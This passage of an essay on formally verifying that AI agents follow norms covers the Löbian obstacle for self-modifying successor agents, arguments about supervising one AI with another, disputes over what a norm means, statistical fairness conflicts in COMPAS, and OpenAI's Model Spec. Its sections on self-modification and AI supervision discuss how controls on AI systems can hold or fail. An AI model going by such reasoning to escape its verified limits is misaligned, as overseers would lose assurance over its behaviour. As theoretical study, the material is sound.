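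A harder problem arises if the successor will also decide what to do by proving things. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a chain of agents, studied by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in which each agent must prove that building the next one satisfies a given condition. Suppose both parent and successor reason in system S. To approve the successor in general, the parent would want to prove in S that whatever the successor proves in S is true. Löb's theorem prevents this. By the theorem, S can prove "if S proves *p*, then *p* is true" only if it proves *p* itself. So if S could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

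The parent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses several ways around it, such as letting the second agent only prove theorems and not act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. It also mentions two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which the chain continues forever without the agents' deductive power falling below a set level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and proposed two that avoid the problem.

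Gumbau Mezquita claims more broadly that no program can predict whether a safe agent will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The argument applies Rice's theorem to the property "this modification leaves the agent's safety status unchanged". It assumes that an agent that never responds counts as unsafe, so it doesn't directly cover prohibitions, which an agent can obey by never responding.

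The conclusion also doesn't follow from the theorem, as the paper's example shows. There, "safe" means that a program gives an output for every input, and the modification stops it from giving an output for any input except 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe can predict the result. The undecidable part is whether the program was safe to begin with.

A dispenser that rewrites its prediction software every night can keep changing its behaviour indefinitely, but if it can't alter the lock, one proof covers all its future versions. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that restricting self-modification avoids the theorem, though it reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement to some extent.

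The same paper argues that supervising one general AI with another doesn't help, because an adequate supervisor would itself be a general AI that needs supervision. This argument doesn't account for supervisors that only check proofs. Lean's kernel can check a proof about a program far more complex than itself without modifying itself.

Keeping the lock also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the parent only has to prove that any dispenser with this lock obeys the ban, and doesn't need to trust the successor's reasoning. Jilk similarly suggested requiring every successor to use the same runtime norm checker, but he saw two drawbacks. The successors would need the same inputs and outputs as the original, and it is unclear whether a program can always recognise which actions amount to installing the checker properly. Engineers can protect the lock's code from changes in a dispenser that updates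 its own software, but if a robot builds another robot out of parts, someone would have to specify which arm movements count as fitting the lock.

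## What does a proof show when people disagree about the norm?

Every proof discussed so far starts from a norm that somebody has already chosen. Jilk assumes throughout his paper that people agree on which consequences are desirable, although he calls that an extremely difficult problem of its own. In practice people often disagree, and a prover can't resolve the disagreement, because it only derives what follows from the norm it is given.

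People may disagree about a number in the norm, the meaning of its words, or the values behind it. How much a proof helps depends on which of these they disagree about.

### Disputes over numbers

In the earlier example of the safe-distance rule, two cars travel at 30 m/s, the follower brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, and the minimum distance is about 111 m. Suppose a manufacturer argues that 6 m/s² is more realistic because modern cars brake harder. With that value, the follower's braking distance falls from 136.125 m to 90.75 m, and the minimum distance falls to 66 m.

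Both theorems are valid, because each has the form "if the follower brakes at least this hard, this distance is enough". The two sides disagree about whether the condition is true, and they can use the formula to calculate how much the outcome depends on it. If a follower keeps a distance of 66 m but can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, in the worst case it hits the stationary car in front at about 69 km/h.

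Measurements can settle part of this dispute, such as how hard cars with worn tyres brake in the rain. But somebody still has to decide whether the rule should allow for the worst car in a hundred or the worst in a million. The longer distance also reduces traffic flow. If all cars are 5 m long and travel at 30 m/s, one lane carries about 930 cars an hour at that distance and about 1,520 at the shorter one. The dispute is therefore partly about how much risk people will accept in return for less congestion.

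In this kind of dispute, a cautious manufacturer can still satisfy both sides, because a car that keeps 111 m also obeys the 66 m rule.

### Disputes over meaning

People can agree on the text of a norm and disagree about what it covers. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly applies to cars, but it is less clear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose, and asked whether the rule would ban a military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial.

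Suppose an agent controls the park gate. The formula is simple: always(vehicle at the gate → keep the gate shut). The dispute is about the definition of "vehicle", which the formula takes for granted. Here are two possible definitions:

| At the gate | "Has a motor" | "Has a licence plate" |
|---|---|---|
| Family car | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Bicycle | Not a vehicle | Not a vehicle |
| Electric wheelchair | Vehicle | Not a vehicle |
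| Ambulance | Vehicle | Vehicle |

A developer could prove that the gate conforms under either definition, and someone who saw only the formula could not tell which one the proof used. Under both definitions the gate keeps out the ambulance, which hardly anyone would want, so the norm needs an exception whichever definition is right.

A gate that keeps out everything with a motor satisfies the ban under both definitions. As with the braking distance, whatever satisfies the stricter reading of a prohibition also satisfies the more lenient one. But this gate also keeps out people in electric wheelchairs, which violates another norm if the law requires the park to be accessible.

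Many such disputes are less obvious. Großmann gives an example from research on removing gender bias from the word associations that language software learns. The researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the link between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which links were harmful stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning, and the phrase "remove gender bias" does not define the difference.

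A court can eventually settle what a law means. Until then, the developer has to pick a reading, and a later ruling may mean that the proof, though still valid, is about the wrong norm. This could easily happen with the clause of the EU AI Act on which eight language models' encodings split evenly.

### Disputes over values: three kinds of fairness

Some disagreements remain even when everyone understands the words and accepts the facts. Dennis and Fisher mention the best-known example, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Small changes in how the story is told change people's judgements, and populations disagree about the correct answer. If people can't say what an agent should do, a developer can't write a specification that requires it.

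Fairness is a more everyday example, and here the conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a tool predicts which defendants will commit another crime and flags some of them as high risk. Three reasonable norms require it to treat two groups equally in the following respects:

- **Precision.** Of the people the tool flags, the same share should go on to reoffend. A judge may care about this, because a flag then means the same thing in both groups.
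- **True-positive rate.** Of the people who reoffend, the tool should flag the same share. Future victims have an interest in this.
- **False-positive rate.** Of the people who don't reoffend, the tool should flag the same share. This matters most to defendants who would have stayed out of trouble.

In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 people in group A reoffend, as do 30 of the 100 in group B. The tool's precision and true-positive rate are both 0.6 in each group, so it satisfies the first two norms.

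| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Everyone flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 20 | 12 |
| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | About 17% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. The developer can't correct this by improving the program while keeping the other figures as they are. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *q* the precision and *t* the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate must be

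*t* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) / *q*

When *t* and *q* are the same in both groups, the group with the higher *p* has the higher false-positive rate. The only exceptions are tools that are always right or always wrong about the people they flag. So proving that the tool satisfies the first two norms also proves that it breaks the third.

The developer can choose which norm to break:

| Equal in both groups | What then differs between A and B |
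|---|---|
| Precision (60%) and true-positive rate (60%) | False-positive rate: 40% and 17% |
| True-positive rate (60%) and false-positive rate (40%) | Precision: 60% and 39% |
| Precision (60%) and false-positive rate (17%) | True-positive rate: 26% and 60% |

A consistency check might not reveal the conflict. If a developer gives a model finder only the three norms, the model finder can satisfy all of them by choosing groups that reoffend at the same rate. The contradiction appears only when someone adds the groups' actual reoffending rates.

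This dispute arose over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both claims could be correct because the two sides were using different norms.

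### What a solver concluded about COMPAS

In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, T.V. and Rao (2025) used the logic solver Z3 to check COMPAS records against five norms. They define a fair system as one that ignores sensitive attributes such as race when it makes decisions. This fourth fairness norm can conflict with the others, since equalizing false-positive rates may require a different threshold for each group.

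| Norm | Result |
|---|---|
| The system may assess people who have prior offences | Satisfied |
| It must assess people without using sensitive attributes | Not satisfied |
| It must not label people as likely reoffenders because of sensitive attributes | Not satisfied |
| It must not give this label to people without prior offences | Not satisfied |
| People with this label can eventually appeal | Satisfied |

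T.V. and Rao conclude that COMPAS fails to be ethical because it does not satisfy all five. The verdict depends on how they connected the words in the norms to the data:

| Phrase in the norm | What it stands for in the data |
|---|---|
| The system considers the person's sensitive attributes | The person is African-American |
| The system labels the person as a likely reoffender | The risk score is 5 or more out of 10 |
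| The system assesses the person | The record marks the person as having reoffended |
| The system lets the person appeal | The person's risk category is "High" |

The first line makes it impossible to find out whether COMPAS used race, because it counts the system as considering the sensitive attributes of every African-American and of nobody else, even if the system assigned its scores by coin toss. The last line is just as odd, because a high risk score doesn't show that anyone can appeal.

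The formulas add further problems. The second norm has the form "it ought to be that if the system does not consider sensitive attributes, it assesses the person". With the meanings in the table, this becomes "it ought to be that everyone who is not African-American has reoffended". The norm is violated if even one white defendant has not reoffended. The third norm forbids the statement "if the system considers sensitive attributes, it labels the person". In standard deontic logic, forbidding "if *p*, then *q*" means requiring *p* and not *q*. Read literally, the norm therefore requires the system to consider everyone's sensitive attributes and label nobody.

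The printed algorithm also introduces "obligatory" and "permitted" as new symbols without giving Z3 any axioms for them. Z3 could therefore satisfy the second norm for any data by making everything obligatory, so the algorithm doesn't explain the reported failure. The paper's example of that failure is a person with a risk score of 1 but a recorded outcome of 1, meaning a repeat offence. This looks like an inaccurate prediction and is not evidence about race.

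T.V. and Rao state that they checked recorded decisions, not the inner workings of COMPAS, and that their results are not claims about the deployed system. They also call fairness "deeply contested" and say that they formalized only some ideas about it. Their paper includes a better test for the use of race, which checks whether the decision stays the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. A developer with access to the program could try to prove this for every possible defendant. Even if the proof succeeded, the program might use a home address as a substitute for race, and people would have to decide whether that breaks the norm.

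### Proving conformance to each rival code

When people disagree about a norm, they can formalize every side's version and compare the results. Benzmüller and colleagues designed LogiKEy partly for this purpose, as a workbench where people can vary ethical theories and the logics underneath them. Bringsjord and colleagues also express no preference between ethical theories. They would let a hospital combine them, with a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a duty-based rule for mercy killing.

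Suppose the people responsible for the pill dispenser can't agree on a code. Code A gives priority to the patient's wishes: answer every request in the next cycle, unless the dispenser has just given a dose. Code B is more cautious and requires two free cycles between doses. If the patient has just made a request, the codes require the following:

| Free cycles since the last dose | Code A | Code B |
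|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait | Wait |
| 1 | Give a dose | Wait |
| 2 or more | Give a dose | Give a dose |

The codes differ in one situation, so the family and the doctors can discuss whether a patient who asks again after one free cycle should get the drug, instead of arguing about autonomy and safety in general. They may find that they agree about values and only need better information about the drug.

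The comparison doesn't tell them which code to choose. Neither does the hospital example. A prover showed that only code O* guarantees the best outcome, but Bringsjord and colleagues had already ranked the outcomes. Someone who thought it right to end one patient's life support to save five others, and to save money on pain relief, would reverse the ranking. The same prover would then show that only code J* guarantees the best outcome.

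Who draws up the list of codes also matters. If the hospital considers only codes that its managers suggested, a comparison can be accurate and still leave out what the patients wanted.

### Proving only what all the codes share

Developers can also prove only that the agent follows the rules all sides accept. Both dispenser codes forbid consecutive doses, so a proof that the agent obeys this ban is useful whichever side wins. The sides may agree on quite a lot. Bringsjord and colleagues expect that any candidate ethical theory will tend to treat harm to humans as unacceptable, except in certain extreme cases.

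Hospitals and armies often need guidance most in extreme cases. The paper's own code J, for example, would have a robot end a patient's life support. People may also agree on a sentence but disagree about what it means. A doctor who delays a painkiller to prevent addiction and a relative who wants it given at once can both accept "do not harm the patient".

The dispenser must also do something when the codes conflict. If the patient asks after one free cycle, giving a dose breaks code B and waiting breaks code A. The dispenser always has a permitted action under either code alone, but not always under both, so the combined norm is not viable in Jilk's sense. A proof about the shared rules still holds, but it doesn't cover the choice people disagree about.

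This approach works best when the disputed norms are all prohibitions and doing nothing is safe. For example, the park gate can stay shut, and a robot inspecting a nuclear site can stop. A dispenser that always waits would never break a ban on doses, but it would not help a patient in pain.

### Verifying the procedure

People who disagree about a decision may still agree on how to make it. A developer could therefore leave the outcome open and prove that the agent consults the right people, records its reasons and allows appeals. Such norms mostly concern events that a computer can record, so they are easy to write in temporal logic:

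- always(decision → next(reason recorded))
- always(appeal → eventually(human review))

Bringsjord and colleagues' robots take a step of this kind when they pause to consult human overseers. Benzmüller and colleagues describe a smart home, designed by other researchers, that starts from the norms of the people with a stake in its behaviour. When these norms conflict, a program that weighs arguments looks for an agreement and explains the decision.

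A procedure such as consultation can also cope with change, because people can repeat it. Großmann points out that norms shift over time and that AI systems may influence the values people later use to judge those systems. A proof about a fixed norm can therefore become out of date.

Großmann discusses a philosophical version of this response, in which developers align AI with principles produced by a fair process. He finds it more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process.

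Majority voting shows that this is a real difficulty. Suppose three overseers rank what the dispenser should do in the disputed situation:

| Overseer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a dose | Call a nurse | Wait |
| 2 | Call a nurse | Wait | Give a dose |
| 3 | Wait | Give a dose | Call a nurse |

Two of the three overseers prefer giving a dose to calling a nurse, two prefer calling a nurse to waiting, and two prefer waiting to giving a dose. Whatever the dispenser does, a majority would have preferred something else. The developers of the controller based on Asimov's laws could exclude such circles because distances in space can't produce them. Since votes can, the hospital would need another rule to break the circle, such as letting the chief doctor decide, and the overseers might not agree on that rule either.

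A procedural requirement can also be easy to satisfy without achieving anything. An agent that records "because the rules require it" after every decision meets a requirement to record reasons. The formula for appeals allows the review to take place after a defendant has served the whole sentence, unless someone adds a deadline. No proof about the agent shows that the human reviewer reads the file before approving the decision. Procedural proofs are still useful because they can rule out decisions that nobody can trace or challenge, but they do not show that the decisions are good.

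### Leaving the norm in ordinary language

Developers of language models usually describe the behaviour they want in ordinary prose instead of writing a complete formal norm. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision of 29 October 2026. As models take more consequential actions, OpenAI wants them to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

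OpenAI's revised Model Spec groups its guidance under five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and care about those it affects. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision removes much of the detailed guidance on style but keeps firm safety boundaries. A "chain of command" sets out which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them.

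Prose has an advantage over formulas because readers supply exceptions that nobody wrote down. A human guard told to keep vehicles out of a park will let an ambulance through, and a capable language model would probably do the same. No sensible reader would take "keep the residents safe" to forbid evacuating them in a fire on the grounds that the lights use electricity.

The drawback is that the text doesn't define an exact set of permitted histories, so there can be no theorem that a model conforms. Testers can compare the model's decisions with human judgements, but where people disagree about those judgements, they also disagree about whether the model passed. In those cases, the model and the company that trained it in effect make the choice. The text also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, current models do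 not yet fully reflect the revised document, and that the company is exploring new training methods.

Examples could narrow the range of interpretations, as court decisions do for a law. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that several considerations already make the answers to many of the new examples obvious. Such examples don't show the model or the reader what the document requires in difficult cases.

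A runtime norm checker can enforce the few rules that people agree on and can state exactly, such as "never e-mail this file to anyone outside the company", and the model can use its judgement within those limits. The proof then covers only these rules, which people are less likely to dispute.

### When nobody can state an acceptable code

Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) argues that building ethics into machines may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent and the complexity of the world. Brundage adds that even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure good results for society.

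Jilk quotes an example from war by Brundage. Whether an attack is lawful may depend on whether a building is a church or a hospital, or whether a woman is pregnant, and an algorithm may be unable to determine these facts. Humans also get them wrong, and Brundage thinks this may reflect a limit on all finite agents rather than a problem that better technology will solve.

None of this contradicts a proof of conformance, which guarantees only that the agent follows a stated norm, but it is a reason not to call the result ethical behaviour. Bringsjord and colleagues want robots to behave in a "certifiably ethical" way, but their certificate shows only that a robot follows the code its overseers chose. An operator with a cruel code could get the same certificate. This is one way machine ethics could succeed technically and still harm society.

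Bringsjord and colleagues strongly recommend against building robots for life-or-death situations when the relevant ethicists and computer scientists can't express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. This seems a sensible minimum, since a team that can't say what a robot should do has nothing to verify and little basis for testing.

However, the recommendation requires only that someone can state a code clearly. "End this patient's life support to save five others" is clear, but most people would reject it. A stricter rule would also require broad agreement on the code, but this might exclude robots from emergency medicine, because people disagree about whom to treat first. Human doctors make such decisions without an agreed code. If no doctor is available, excluding robots also leads to deaths, so a hospital can't avoid the dispute by refusing to use them.

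### Can a proof give a norm authority it has not earned?

In a dispute about values, a proof can show what each side's principles imply, but it doesn't require either side to accept the other's principles. Bringsjord and colleagues describe their work as being in the spirit of Gottfried Leibniz's dream that philosophers would one day settle their disputes by saying "Let us calculate", as accountants do. Calculation helps two accountants because they already agree on the rules of bookkeeping, whereas people who disagree about values may not share the principles a proof would start from.

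People may hear the result of a proof without its premises. "A theorem prover found this system fair" sounds like a discovery about the system, although much of the result may come from the definition of fairness. T.V. and Rao's axioms are an extreme example. One states that any AI system is ethical if an external algorithm explains its decisions, and another states that ethical systems are always fair. It follows in one step that adding an explanation tool makes any system permanently fair. A company that adopted these axioms could advertise a valid formal proof of fairness.

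A company can also choose the norm after seeing the results. Because the three statistical fairness norms conflict, a company whose tool satisfies one of them can present that one as the definition of fairness and publish a proof that the tool satisfies it. Committing to a norm before testing the tool would make this harder.

*Why machines cannot be moral* raises a more general doubt about accepting moral authority from a machine. It argues that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person who makes it. This matters little for a braking distance but much more when a family asks why a hospital ended a relative's life support, because they will want an answer from a person responsible for the decision and a derivation is a poor substitute for that.

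On the other hand, formalizing a norm can make a dispute explicit. The survey *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* lists the possibility of improving people's ethics, as well as machines', among the reasons for pursuing the field. For example, someone could sincerely promise a tool that was fair in all three ways, until the fairness arithmetic showed that this was impossible for groups with different rates of reoffending. Similarly, a critic can object much more precisely to an axiom about explanation tools than to a vague statement that "explainability supports fairness".

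A single formula often doesn't reveal a disagreement about the norm. The formula for the park gate looks complete, and nothing in it shows that people disagree about wheelchairs. The disagreement becomes visible when someone compares the formula with a second definition and looks for a case where the two differ. Solvers are good at finding such cases, so it would be reasonable to expect them alongside a proof. The developer of the tool that predicts reoffending would then publish the proof of equal precision and equal true-positive rates along with its consequence, which is that among people who would not have reoffended, the tool flags 40% in one group and about 17% in the other. A defendant's lawyer could use those figures without reading any logic.
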